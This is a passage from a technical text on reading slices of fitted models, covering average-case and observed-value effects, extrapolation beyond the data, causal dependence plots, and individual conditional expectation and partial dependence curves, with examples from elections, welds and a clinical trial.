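The second-order approximation fails here. It gives a slope of 0.25 − 0.56 = −0.31, although $p$ rises with $x$ for everyone. The two groups are too far from the mean for a local expansion to be accurate. With $u = \pm 0.5$, it would have given 0.234, close to the true value of 0.235.

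If the analyst plots the log-odds instead, the problem disappears, because $x + u$ is additive and every slice is a straight line with the same slope. So whether two inputs interact depends on the scale of the output. But a log-odds plot doesn't directly show how much the probability changes, since the same step in log-odds changes the probability much more near 0.5 than near 0 or 1.

Political scientists have argued about this choice because they often model yes-or-no outcomes such as votes. Hanmer and Kalkan (2013), in *Behind the Curve*, compare two ways of reporting an input's effect. The "average-case" approach computes the effect with the other inputs at their means. The "observed-value" approach computes it for each person in the sample, using that person's own values, and then averages the results. They found that 68% of the relevant 2006 articles in three leading journals used the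 average case and 1% used observed values. Most of the rest reported no such effects or didn't make their method clear.

One study tested how much it matters to hold the other inputs at average values, using a model of the 2004 American presidential election fitted to survey data from 383 voters. The average case took the most common value for each yes-or-no input and the average, rounded to a whole number, for other categories. Nobody in the survey matched the result, a 48-year-old white woman who was politically independent and moderate, with a two-year college degree and an income of $45,000 to $50,000.

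| | Average case | Observed values |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of voting for Bush | 60% | 51% |
| Same, if the voter thinks the economy is much better | 87% | 64% |
| Change when "the same" economy becomes "somewhat worse" | 17 points | 4 points |

The reason is much the same as in the example with $u = \pm 3$. Most voters had largely made up their minds. In the fitted model, a strong Democrat and an otherwise identical strong Republican are 3.5 units apart on a scale where the probability goes from 2% to 98% over four units. An opinion about the economy can hardly change the predicted probability for voters at either end, but it can change it for an independent near the middle.

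Hanmer and Kalkan also note that Bush's actual share of the vote was 51%, which matches the observed-value figure. Averaging the predictions of a model of this kind almost automatically reproduces the share of Bush voters in its sample, so the match mostly shows that the sample was representative.

Their main argument against the average case is that researchers collect a sample to learn about a population, and nobody has a theory about independent 48-year-old women with a particular income. The average case can also be impossible. If race is a yes-or-no input, its mean describes someone who is 12% black. If the inputs include age and age squared, their means in the survey are 47 and 2,528, but a squared age of 2,528 corresponds to an age of 50.

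The arguments for using the mean are that it is simple and that it describes one definite case. Hanmer and Kalkan quote a textbook by Gary King, which calls the sample mean probably the most obvious value to use because it is the most typical. Popular software also made it the default. Hanmer and Kalkan accept that a single case can be worth studying, such as a particular senator's vote, but they want a reason for choosing it and the average effect alongside it. *Estimating predicted probabilities from logistic regression* (2014) treats the methods more neutrally, as answers about different target populations. Hanmer and Kalkan concede something similar when they describe their simulations, where each approach recovers its own true value. A slice at the mean correctly describes a case at the mean, but it is a mistake to report it as the effect in the population.

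In Hanmer and Kalkan's simulations, the observed-value approach had the practical advantage of being less sensitive to an omitted input when the inputs were uncorrelated. With three such inputs, the effect of one was 0.400 for the average case and 0.230 averaged over the observed cases. Leaving out another input lowered the first figure by 0.097 and changed the second by only 0.001. When the inputs were strongly correlated, leaving one out badly distorted both figures.

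More data does not close the gap. Hanmer and Kalkan mention in *Supplemental Information* that a well-known econometrics textbook once claimed the two approaches agree in large samples and corrected this in its next edition. They also use a second-order expansion to predict which effect will be larger. For their type of model, the average-case effect should be larger when the average case has a probability between about 16% and 84%, as it does in the election example. The rule also gets the direction right in the simulation, but the expansion gives an average effect of about 0.02, while the true value is 0.230.

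### MacKay's hot-water forecast

In the energy contest, MacKay's forecast of hot water use depended on a change that one slice could not have shown. In his training data, which ran from September to December 1989, hot water use was strongly correlated with outdoor temperature. The scatter plot of his predictions for the test period showed the building using more hot water than before at the same temperature. This surprised MacKay, but the measurements later showed the same shift.

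Most of the other contestants missed it. In the table, a negative bias means the predictions were too low on average. Both columns are percentages of mean consumption.

| Entry | Mean bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| MacKay | −5.8 | 15.2 |
| MacKay, with ARD switched off afterwards | −3.5 | 14.2 |
| Second place overall | −27.3 | 30.6 |
| Median of all entries | −27.0 | 31.0 |

A much later attempt did little better than the median. Behl (2015), in *Evaluation of DR-Advisor on the ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor Shootout Challenge*, trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and got a typical error of 28.1% for hot water. Its inputs were the current weather, the hour and the type of day, and Behl lists none for past weather or the time of year. MacKay's models had both, and relied heavily on the time of year. The choice of inputs therefore plausibly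 explains MacKay's success, though Behl notes that the network design or training could also be responsible.

Suppose MacKay had drawn a slice for temperature at the training means. He had encoded the time of year as the cosine of an angle that goes round once a year. If the angle starts at New Year, the cosine averages about 0.41 in the training data, which corresponds to late October, and about 0.86 in the test data, which corresponds to the end of January. The slice would therefore have shown how the use of hot water depends on temperature in late October, after an average autumn week. The shift is a difference between that curve and the one for winter, so no single temperature slice can show it, however accurate.

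A slice for the time of year would have shown some seasonal change, but only at the average autumn temperature, so it could not have shown whether the change differed between cold and mild days.

MacKay's scatter plot doesn't show whether temperature interacts with the other inputs either. The season and the recent weather may add the same amount to consumption at every temperature. In that case there is no interaction, and the autumn slice has the right shape for winter but lies too low. Or consumption may respond to temperature differently in winter, which would be an interaction. Since the other inputs vary along with temperature in a scatter plot, two clouds of points could have different slopes without any interaction, or similar slopes despite one. MacKay took the result as a sign that his non-linear models had found real structure in the data, but a linear model with an input for the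 season could also have produced a change of level.

Part of the measured shift may have come from the computer science department moving out of the building rather than from the inputs. Electricity use was about 50 kilowatts lower than the models predicted, and with less waste heat from equipment, the heating would have to supply about 0.17 million Btu more per hour. By MacKay's estimate, that is only about a fifth of the shift. It is close to the 0.2 million Btu by which his heating predictions fell short, but cooling water use was also 0.2 million Btu higher than predicted, when less waste heat should have reduced it.

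Two slices of the trained network, one anchored at a typical autumn day and one at a typical winter day, would have been enough to test whether the response to temperature differs between those days. If the curves were not parallel, that would mean temperature interacts with at least one of the inputs that changed between the anchors.

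## Slices through places where there are no data

In the energy contest, MacKay's networks received the current temperature and its averages over the past 2.5, 24, 72 and 144 hours. A slice for the current temperature runs from the coldest hour in the data to the hottest while all four averages stay at their means. The hot end of the slice therefore represents an hour of extreme heat right after two and a half hours of mild weather. The data almost certainly contain no such hour, so the prediction there depends on how the network extrapolates. This can happen whenever inputs are correlated, as they nearly always are in real data.

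### How fast a slice leaves the data

Take two standard normal inputs with a correlation of 0.95. The data form a narrow cloud along the diagonal, and the slice for $x_1$ cuts across it along the line $x_2 = 0$. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point $x$ is from the mean $m$, allowing for the correlation:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-m)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-m)},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. With a single input, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. For two standard normal inputs with correlation $\rho$,

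$$d^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 2\rho x_1x_2 + x_2^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

| Value of $x_1$ | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance on the slice, where $x_2 = 0$ | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Share of cases further out | 28% | 0.6% | 1 in 800 million |
| Distance on the diagonal, where $x_2 = x_1$ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Share of cases further out | 88% | 60% | 13% |

Neither coordinate of the point (2, 0) is unusual on its own. About one case in 22 has an $x_1$ at least two standard deviations from the mean, and zero is the average of $x_2$, but the data include no cases near this combination. Bhadeshia, Dimitriu and colleagues note in *Performance of neural networks in materials science* (2009) that, unless the data fill the input space evenly, a point can be an extrapolation even if every input is within its range.

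With more inputs, no single pair has to be strongly correlated. Along a slice through the mean, the distance is

$$d = \frac{|x_j - m_j|}{\sigma_j\sqrt{1-R_j^2}},$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of input $j$ and $R_j^2$ is the share of its variance that a linear regression on the other inputs explains. Nine independent inputs that each have a correlation of only 0.32 with $x_j$ together explain about 90% of its variance. The slice then leaves the data about as fast as in the table.

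A model's predictions in places without data depend on the type of model. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, trained random forests on 200 points from $y = x_1 + \text{noise}$, with a second input that had no effect but a correlation of 0.9 with the first. The forests' predictions depended almost only on $x_1$ where there were data, but they also changed with $x_2$ in the empty corners. A tree can only predict averages of training outputs, so its prediction for a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$ comes from points at one end of the data cloud or the other. A slice for $x_2$ that passes through such a corner would show an effect that doesn't exist.

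Hooker and Mentch also tested neural networks on a linear function of ten inputs. When two of the inputs had a correlation of 0.9, slices through cases typical of the data differed considerably from the true lines. Linear models gave the right slopes whatever the correlation, but the true function was also linear, so extrapolating in a straight line was correct. They extend their criticism to other methods that change inputs one at a time. Points away from the data also affect some ways of computing Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among the inputs.

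### Anchor points that no case can have

The anchor point can lie outside the data. Suppose the data points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. Their mean is at the centre, one unit away from every point, so each slice through the mean crosses the empty interior and meets the data only at its two ends. The correlation between the two inputs is zero, and the Mahalanobis distance is zero at the mean by definition, so neither can be used to detect the problem. This situation occurs in practice when a model receives the hour of the day as the sine and cosine of an angle, which places the data on a circle whose centre doesn't correspond to any hour.

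If an input has only two possible values, no case has a value equal to the mean unless all cases share one value. Hooker and Mentch mention a model that includes both gender and pregnancy, where changing one input at a time produces pregnant men. Some inputs can't be changed separately at all. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) gives the example of a country's population, total output and output per head. Any two of these determine the third, so a slice that changes only one describes a country whose figures are inconsistent.

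### The weld study

The weld toughness study by Bhadeshia and colleagues has examples of most of these problems and ways around them. One of the network's 14 inputs was the welding process, coded as −0.5 for manual metal arc welding and +0.5 for submerged arc welding. An average of these codes describes an imaginary weld made partly by each process. Because the network is non-linear, its prediction for this weld is generally not the average of its predictions for the two real processes. This could matter a good deal, since the process was among the most relevant inputs. Bhadeshia and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating their curves for manual metal arc welds only.

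The microstructure inputs are harder to handle. The part of the weld that later passes don't reheat contains three forms of iron called allotriomorphic, acicular and Widmanstätten ferrite. Their mean percentages are 31, 55 and 14, which add to 100. The relevance chart lists only the first two as inputs, presumably because they determine the third. A slice for acicular ferrite therefore also changes the Widmanstätten ferrite without showing it.

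Acicular ferrite ranges from 11 to 81% in the data. With allotriomorphic ferrite held at its mean of 31%, Widmanstätten ferrite would have to make up 58% of the metal at the low end of the slice and −12% at the high end. No weld had more than 35% Widmanstätten ferrite. All three percentages stay within their observed ranges only between 34 and 69% acicular ferrite.

Bhadeshia and colleagues used their network to test a common argument among metallurgists, that acicular ferrite makes tougher welds than Widmanstätten ferrite because its less orderly plates deflect cracks. They set allotriomorphic ferrite to zero and let acicular and Widmanstätten ferrite replace each other, with acicular ferrite at 30, 50, 70 and 90%. As they had expected, the network predicted that more acicular ferrite improves toughness at low temperatures but not at high ones. They called the results "exciting". However,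 every weld in the data had at least 16% allotriomorphic ferrite, so the whole calculation is an extrapolation. The agreement with theory is encouraging, but I wouldn't count it as an independent test of the theory.

In the curves for manganese and carbon, the physical model of welding changed the other inputs too. As manganese rose from 0.5 to 2.0%, the calculated acicular ferrite rose from 35 to 67%, and the yield strength also rose. At low temperatures, more acicular ferrite increases toughness but more strength reduces it, which is how Bhadeshia and colleagues explain the peak at 1.5% manganese. At high temperatures, where the metal tears instead of splitting, predicted toughness fell as the metal got stronger. A slice with the other inputs at their means would have held strength at 471 megapascals and acicular ferrite at 55%, so it would have left out both effects.

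Even these curves lie partly outside the data, because no weld had less than 0.77% manganese. The composition printed for the other elements includes 0.0025% oxygen and 0.0005% nitrogen, but the lowest values in the data are 0.0234% and 0.0026%. The printed values are probably misprints, since both would be within range if they were ten times higher, though oxygen would be only just above its minimum.

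Oxygen was the only element they varied alone, and they took it far beyond the training range of 234 to 821 parts per million. At low concentrations, the predicted toughness rose with oxygen. They found this "strange", because oxide particles can start a fracture, so more oxygen should only lower toughness if the microstructure stays the same. They concluded that such extrapolations are "not terribly useful".

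The strange trend may arise because oxygen also helps acicular ferrite to form. If the two tended to rise together in the training welds, the effect the network learned for oxygen could include some of the benefit of acicular ferrite. But the curve could also be wrong because it lies so far outside the data.

### Changing one input in the model and in the world

A slice for manganese shows what the model predicts if the manganese content changes and every other input stays the same, but a manufacturer who wants to add manganese needs to know what will happen to the weld, including its strength and microstructure.

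Suppose that each of the other inputs responds to $x_j$ through a known function, $x_k = g_k(x_j)$. By the chain rule, the prediction then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d f}{d x_j} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} + \sum_{k \ne j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}\, g_k'(x_j).$$

The first term on the right is the direct effect, which a slice shows at its anchor point. The sum contains the indirect effects through the other inputs, and together they make up the total effect. When Bhadeshia and colleagues attribute carbon's low relevance to its influence on strength and microstructure, they claim that its direct effect is small and its indirect effects are large.

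The direct and total effects can even have opposite signs. Loftus and colleagues use an artificial example in which parental income $P$ affects school funding $F$, and both affect graduates' starting salary $S$. Apart from noise,

$$F = 2P^3, \qquad S = F - P^2,$$

with $P$ spread evenly between 0 and 1.5. At the mean funding of 1.69, a slice of the true function for $P$ falls from 1.69 to −0.56. If funding responds to income, however, the salary is $2P^3 - P^2$, which dips very slightly at first and then rises to 4.5.

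This slice also passes through a region with no data. At $P = 1.5$, funding averages about 6.75 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the slice point is 25 standard deviations below the mean. When Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest on data from this example, the forest's direct effect of income, averaged over the data, rose with income instead of falling. This is probably because the training data had no cases of high income with low funding, so the forest could not learn the effect of income by itself.

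Causal dependence plots are meant to show total effects. The analyst supplies a causal model, which specifies how the inputs influence each other. For each data point, the method sets $x_j$ to a new value, uses the causal model to recalculate the inputs that depend on it, and passes the result to $f$. Repeating this over the range of $x_j$ gives one curve per data point, and the plot shows these curves and their average. Bhadeshia and colleagues did much the same in 1995, with a physical model of welding and a single base composition.

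The drawback is that someone has to know how the inputs influence each other. Loftus and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong causal model can give a misleading plot. If several causal models are plausible, they suggest plotting the range of resulting curves. They also argue that an analyst who wants a causal explanation can't avoid causal assumptions. I agree, since holding the other inputs fixed also gives the wrong total effect if they respond to $x_j$.

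### When a curve shows a causal effect

Even a total-effect curve describes only the model's predictions. Zhao and Hastie examine when a plot of a fitted function shows a causal effect in the world, in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (2019 manuscript, published in 2021). They require a model that predicts well, enough knowledge of the subject to draw a diagram of causes, and a suitable plot. The diagram has to satisfy the "back-door criterion", which has two parts:

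1. None of the held inputs is an effect of $x_j$, direct or indirect.
2. The held inputs block every path that links $x_j$ to the output through an arrow pointing into $x_j$. Typically, such a path runs through a common cause of the two.

If both conditions hold, the average of the slices over the data estimates the total effect of $x_j$. A single slice then estimates the effect for cases like its anchor point, if such cases exist. Adding inputs doesn't always make the second condition easier to meet, because holding a common effect of two variables fixed can create a link between them.

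A slice for carbon in the weld network fails the first condition because strength and microstructure are effects of carbon. The slice can at best show a "controlled direct effect", which is the effect carbon would have if something kept strength and microstructure at their anchor values.

Zhao and Hastie illustrate the difference with house prices in 506 areas of Boston. In the raw data, prices rise with distance from the city's employment centres. They read this as the total effect of distance, because the other inputs are unlikely to affect location. In slices of a random forest, which hold crime and the other inputs fixed, predicted prices fall with distance, mainly very close to the centres. They conclude that people will pay more to live near the centres if everything else is equal, but that areas at different distances usually differ in other ways too.

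Zhao and Hastie also recall a model of pneumonia deaths in which patients with asthma appeared less likely to die, because the hospitals' policy was to send them straight to intensive care. A slice for asthma could be accurate as long as that policy remained in place, but using it to decide who needs intensive care would be dangerous. Zhao and Hastie recommend using such plots to suggest causal hypotheses, then testing these in an experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

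### What error bars can and cannot detect

Error bars are the most convenient check on a slice, since Bayesian networks and Gaussian processes already supply them. This check can work well. Windsor, Cottrell and Kemp (2008), in *Prediction of yield stress in highly irradiated ferritic steels*, used MacKay's own program on 1,811 irradiated steels. They trained it on steels with up to 30 displacements per atom, a measure of radiation damage, and tested it on the 4.5% with more. The predictions were fairly good, and the worst ones generally had large error bars.

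But some error bars can't warn of extrapolation. Bhadeshia, Dimitriu and colleagues distinguish noise, the scatter between repeated experiments, from modelling uncertainty, the disagreement between functions that fit the data equally well. An error bar that contains only noise has the same width everywhere, so it doesn't show where data are missing. A single best-fit network has the same limitation. When they scored about 100 papers on neural networks, 66 got a point only for creating a model, so none of those 66 gave a modelling uncertainty.

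Even a Bayesian error bar assumes that the model is right. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, illustrate this with a straight line and a parabola that are indistinguishable within the range of the data. Beyond that range, the parabola falls outside the line's confidence band, even though the band widens.

Correlated inputs can cause a less obvious failure. Suppose that $y = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ plus noise, and the inputs again have a correlation of 0.95. Since $x_2$ adds little information once $x_1$ is known, automatic relevance determination may switch it off if the data are few or noisy. A Gaussian process that ignores $x_2$ gives the same prediction and error bar at (2, 0) as at (2, 2), where there are data. The prediction will be close to 2, but the true value at (2, 0) is 1. Averaging over many settings of the relevance constants, instead of using only the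 best, would widen the error bar at (2, 0), because some of those settings keep $x_2$.

### Checking the inputs directly

Other checks use only the positions of the data points, so they don't depend on the model at all. King and Zeng show why distance matters. Take two models $g_1$ and $g_2$ that nearly agree at some central point $x^*$, and whose slopes never exceed $L_1$ and $L_2$. Neither can move away from its value at $x^*$ faster than its maximum slope allows, so

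$$|g_1(x) - g_2(x)| \le (L_1 + L_2)\,\|x - x^*\| + |g_1(x^*) - g_2(x^*)|.$$

The further $x$ is from the data, the more two equally good models can disagree, though they may still agree.

To decide whether a point is too far away, they use the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains all the data points. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. A point $x$ is inside the hull if it is a weighted average of the data points,

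$$x = \sum_i \lambda_i x_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

Constructing the hull itself is impractical with many inputs. For 100 points and 14 inputs, it can have around $10^{14}$ faces. But linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can determine within seconds whether suitable weights exist.

King and Zeng applied the test to a common question in political science, the effect of democracy. They took 5,814 records, each describing one country in one year, and switched every autocracy to a full democracy and vice versa, leaving the other inputs alone. Only 28.4% of the altered records were inside the hull. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 was inside, but Canada as an autocracy in 1996 was not.

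The hull test has a serious gap for slice plots. The mean of the data is always inside the hull, since it is the weighted average of the data points with equal weights, so the test passes the centre of the ring and the weld made by a mixture of two processes. King and Zeng recognise that the hull can contain empty regions, and recommend also measuring the distance to each data point. But their measure averages the differences over all the inputs, so with 14 inputs an impossible value of one of them adds little to the distance. A process code of zero adds less than 0.04 to the distance from every weld, on a scale where 1 is the full width of the data.

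With many inputs, the hull test can also be far too strict. Suppose a model has 14 independent standard normal inputs and 100 training points. A new case from the same population is typically 3.7 standard deviations from the mean. Measured in the direction of that case, the furthest training point is usually only about 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, so the new case is outside the hull. The test would thus reject nearly every ordinary case and accept the mean. King and Zeng (2009) concede in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* that their measures may be too conservative if a researcher can justify stronger assumptions about the data and the model.

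Hooker had earlier proposed a graded score, which compares the density $p(x)$ of the training data with the density $u(x)$ of points spread evenly over the input space:

$$R(x) = \frac{u(x)}{u(x) + p(x)}.$$

In the example with two correlated inputs, if the even spread covers the square from −3 to 3, the score is 0.05 at the mean, 0.90 at (1, 0) and practically 1 at (2, 0), but only 0.30 at (2, 2). Unlike the hull test, the score would also flag the empty centre of the ring. But it depends on the density of the data, which is very hard to estimate with more than a few inputs.

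The analyst can also show on the plot which parts of a slice the data support. Tick marks for the observed values of $x_j$ are not enough, because they include cases whose other inputs are far from the anchor point. Hooker and Mentch draw each curve as a solid line only over the range that $x_j$ can take given the other inputs. In the same example, 95% of the cases with $x_2 = 0$ have an $x_1$ between −0.61 and 0.61, so only that part of the slice would be solid. This method requires an estimate of how the inputs depend on each other, and it is meaningless if no case can have the anchor values. Accumulated local effects avoid moving far from the data by using only small changes near real cases.

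## Many slices instead of one: individual curves and partial dependence

The anchor point of a slice can be a real data point instead of the mean. The held inputs then describe a case that occurred, and the curve passes through at least one place where there are data. But a single real case is not necessarily more typical than the mean, so analysts usually draw a slice through every data point and look at the curves together.

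### One curve per data point

Goldstein and colleagues call these slices individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. If $c_i$ stands for the held inputs at data point $i$, its ICE curve for input $j$ is

$$s_j^{(i)}(x_j) = f(x_j, c_i).$$

To draw the whole set:

1. Choose $m$ grid values for input $j$, for example 20 quantiles of the observed values.
2. Take one data point, replace its value of input $j$ with each grid value in turn, and record the $m$ predictions.
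3. Join the predictions with a line, and put a dot at the point's real value of input $j$.
4. Do the same for the other data points.

With $n$ data points this takes $n \times m$ evaluations of $f$ per input. For a network with 14 inputs, 100 training points and a grid of 20 values, that is 28,000 evaluations in total, which takes well under a second at a million evaluations per second. Goldstein and colleagues use every observed value as a grid value, which takes $n^2$ evaluations per input, or a million for 1,000 points. They say the closest earlier work is a 2000 paper in which Plate and others plotted a neural network's predictions against each input at points sampled from the input space.

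*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, gives the usual rule that parallel curves mean the input acts additively, and diverging or crossing curves mean it interacts with other inputs. As with single slices, the result depends on the output scale, so a clinical model that is additive in log-odds has probability curves that aren't parallel.

Curves that start at very different heights are hard to compare by eye, so Goldstein and colleagues also draw centred curves, which subtract each curve's value at a reference point, usually the lowest value of $x_j$. With that choice, all the curves start at zero, and their heights at the right-hand end show the total change over the range. A third version plots the slope of each curve. Without interactions, all the slope curves coincide, so where they spread out, $x_j$ interacts with other variables. This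 works less well for models built from decision trees, which fit step functions whose slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps. Goldstein and colleagues smooth the curves before computing slopes, so the result depends partly on the smoothing.

For $f = x_1x_2$, with both inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the ICE curves for $x_1$ are straight lines that all cross at $x_1 = 0$. After centring at $x_1 = -1$, they fan out from a single point to heights between −2 and 2 at $x_1 = 1$. The interaction is visible in any of these plots but not in the slice at the mean.

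### Averaging the curves

The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced partial dependence in 2001. It is the average prediction when input $j$ has a given value and the other inputs vary as they do in the population:

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(x_j) = \mathbb{E}_C\big[f(x_j, C)\big] \approx \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(x_j, c_i).$$

Here $C$ is a random draw of the other inputs, made without regard to the value of $x_j$. The estimate on the right is the average of the ICE curves, so once they have been computed it needs no further model evaluations. It extends Hanmer and Kalkan's observed-value approach from a single effect to a whole curve.

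Goldstein and colleagues use their function from earlier, in which $x_2$ has a slope of −5 when $x_3$ is negative and 5 otherwise, to show what the average can hide. They drew 1,000 points and fitted a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, and chose the number of trees by cross-validation. The partial dependence curve for $x_2$ was nearly flat, as if $x_2$ hardly mattered. The ICE curves formed a cross, with some rising and others falling in roughly straight lines. A slice at the means would have shown only one arm of this cross.

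The three plots compare as follows for functions that have already come up:

| Function and input | Slice at the means | ICE curves | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$, input $x_1$ | flat | lines with slopes from −1 to 1 | flat |
| $x_1x_2^2$, input $x_1$ | flat | lines with slopes from 0 to 1 | line with slope 1/3 |
| Goldstein's function, input $x_2$ | slope 5 or −5 | a cross | flat |

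Averaging makes the curve more stable. In Goldstein's example, the slope of the true function's average curve is ten times the share of points with $x_3 \ge 0$, minus 5. Over repeated samples of 1,000 points, this slope has a standard deviation of only 0.16, while the slope at the means switches between −5 and 5. In the second row, averaging also recovers an effect that the slice at the means misses. The flat line in the third row is an accurate average, but no individual case has a flat effect.

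Goldstein and colleagues used data from a clinical trial in which 156 patients received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. They modelled depression scores after 15 weeks using the treatment and 37 other inputs, such as age and medical history. Partial dependence showed no difference between the treatments, so a doctor who saw only this average would conclude that the choice doesn't matter. For individual patients, however, switching treatment changed the predicted score by anything from −3 to +3 points, almost 20% of the observed range. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

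### Finding out which inputs change the shape

A plot of several hundred ICE curves shows an interaction, but not which inputs are responsible. Liu and Hiabu call this the "spaghetti plot" problem. They add that the curves don't show whether the underlying function is additive or multiplicative, and that any single summary of the curves needs its own justification.

*Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) proposes such a summary. It computes the standard deviation of each ICE curve, then takes the mean and the spread of these numbers over the data. The mean ranks inputs much better than the height of a slice does. For $x_1 + 3x_2x_3$ with standard normal inputs, the mean is 1 for $x_1$ and about 2.4 for each of the other two, whose slices at the means are flat. But the spread can miss an interaction. In Goldstein's function,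 every ICE curve for $x_2$ has a slope of either 5 or −5, so the standard deviations are all equal and their spread is zero.

Another option is to colour the curves by a second input, as Goldstein and colleagues did with marital status. This tests one suspect at a time. Zhang and Apley instead arrange the curves in order. They approximate $f$ by a function $g(x_j, h)$, where $h$ is a learned combination of all the other inputs, and draw $g$ as a surface over $x_j$ and $h$. Their example is the displacement of a wave,

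$$f = x_1\sin(2\pi x_3/x_2 + x_4),$$

whose ICE curves for the amplitude $x_1$ are straight lines with many different slopes. On the surface, these lines lie side by side, and the slope rises and falls regularly as $h$ changes. The approximation explained 99.8% of the variation in $f$ when they singled out $x_1$, but it was considerably worse for the other three inputs. The user also still has to find out what $h$ depends on.

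A decision tree can do the sorting in terms of the original inputs. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, split the data into regions so that the ICE curves within each region have similar shapes. They first subtract from each curve its own average over the grid, which removes differences in height. Let $\tilde s^{(i)}$ be the result for data point $i$, and $\bar s_R$ the average of these curves in region $R$. The remaining disagreement in the region is

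$$D(R) = \sum_{k=1}^m\sum_{i \in R}\big[\tilde s^{(i)}(z_k) - \bar s_R(z_k)\big]^2,$$

where $z_1, \dots, z_m$ are the grid values. The algorithm tries every split on every other input, keeps the one that leaves the smallest total disagreement, and repeats the search in both parts. Each final region gets its own partial dependence curve.

They tested this on 500 points from

$$y = 0.2x_1 - 8x_2 + 8x_2\,[x_1 > 0] + 16x_2\,[x_3 = 0] + \text{noise},$$

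where $x_3$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The true effect of $x_2$ has a slope of 16, 8, 0 or −8, depending on $x_1$ and $x_3$. The average slope is 4, which is wrong for every point. Working from a random forest, the algorithm split first on $x_3$ and then on $x_1$ in both halves. The first split removed 83.5% of the disagreement and the other two removed 14%. For a perfect model the shares would have been 80% and 20%.

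An earlier method, VINE, clusters the curves by slope and then looks for inputs that explain the clusters. With two clusters, it divided the same data sensibly, but with five it grouped curves of different shapes together. REPID avoids this because it considers only groups that a simple rule can describe.

The regions are less clean on real data. For a random forest trained on 891 *Titanic* passengers, overall partial dependence showed predicted survival falling with age up to about 20 and then levelling off. Splits on sex, class, fare and port of embarkation removed 64% of the disagreement. Among men in the middle and lower classes, predicted survival fell steeply from infancy until somewhere between the ages of 20 and 30. Among women in the upper two classes, it was high at every age.

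A gradual interaction needs more regions. For $x_1x_2$, splitting at $x_2 = 0$ gives two average lines with slopes of −½ and ½ and removes 75% of the disagreement. Four equal regions remove 94%. The search can also fail entirely, because it evaluates only one split at a time. Suppose $f = x_1x_2x_3$, where $x_2$ and $x_3$ are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Half of the ICE curves for $x_1$ rise and half fall. Splitting on $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone leaves the same mixture on both sides, and the curves separate only after splitting on both.

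REPID also finds different regions for each input, which is confusing if several inputs are of interest. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to find common regions for a chosen set of inputs, and to work with accumulated local effects and other curves besides ICE. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, the effect of the hour of the day has a different shape on working days and days off, a difference hidden in the overall average.

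### Slices by hand and slices between data points

With an interactive plot, the analyst can choose an anchor, look at its slices and move on to another. A static alternative is the trellis plot, which shows $f$ against two inputs in a separate panel for each combination of the other inputs' values. Zhang and Apley find trellis plots clear for three inputs but cumbersome for more. Interactive software doesn't need to show all the panels at once, and Sliceplorer, by Torsney-Weir and colleagues, also lets the analyst compare slices through many sampled points.

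Slices through one well-chosen anchor can be informative. In *Ceteris Paribus Plots*, the anchor is a winter day with good weather, and the slices of a bicycle rental model show that the prediction depends most on how many bicycles people rented two days earlier. Plotting several models through the same anchor is also useful. In the chapter's comparison for temperature, the linear model gives a straight line, the decision tree a single jump, and two other models a smooth rise that levels off. If models fit the data about equally well but disagree along part of a slice, the data probably provide little information about that part.

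However, when there are many inputs, few data points lie near any particular slice. Suppose a data set has 1,000 points and 14 independent standard normal inputs. Around a randomly chosen data point, there are on average only 0.2 others within one standard deviation of it in all 13 inputs held fixed. An interactive plot can show the analyst how few points lie near a slice, but it can't add data there.

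A slice can also run from one data point to another. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, draw two training examples $x_a$ and $x_b$ at random and evaluate the network along

$$x(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)x_a + \lambda x_b, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

All the inputs change together, so the path stays in a region of plausible data more often than when only one changes. In a correlated cloud, no point on the line is farther from the mean, in Mahalanobis distance, than the farther of its two ends. But the line can still cross a hole in the data, such as the centre of a ring. If its ends are welds made by two different processes, its midpoint describes a mixture of both.

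A path that changes several inputs at once can reveal their joint effect. For $x_1x_2$, the line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) gives a parabola that falls from 1 to 0 and rises back to 1, although every one-input slice is straight. But the curve can't be divided among the inputs, so it doesn't show what any one of them does.

Teney and colleagues instead wanted to measure how complicated a network's fitted function is, so they added up the absolute changes in the prediction along each path and averaged the totals over many paths. They trained networks on standard image collections, either to sort the images into classes or to predict the class label as a number. More complicated functions were more accurate at predicting the label as a number, but not at sorting images into classes. A measure like this could indicate whether a few smooth slices at the mean are typical of a model, but it can't explain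 those slices.

### What ICE curves still get wrong

Each ICE curve starts from a real case but still varies only one input, so most of the curve can lie outside the data. Goldstein and colleagues trained a random forest on 1,000 points with two inputs, none of which had positive values of both. The response was $y = 10x_1^2 + [x_2 \ge 0]$ plus a little noise. The ICE curves for points with $x_2 \ge 0$ rose with $x_1$ even where $x_1$ was positive. This happens to match the formula, but the forest had no data there and had carried the pattern over from elsewhere. The dots marking the observed values made this visible, because none lay on that part of the curves.

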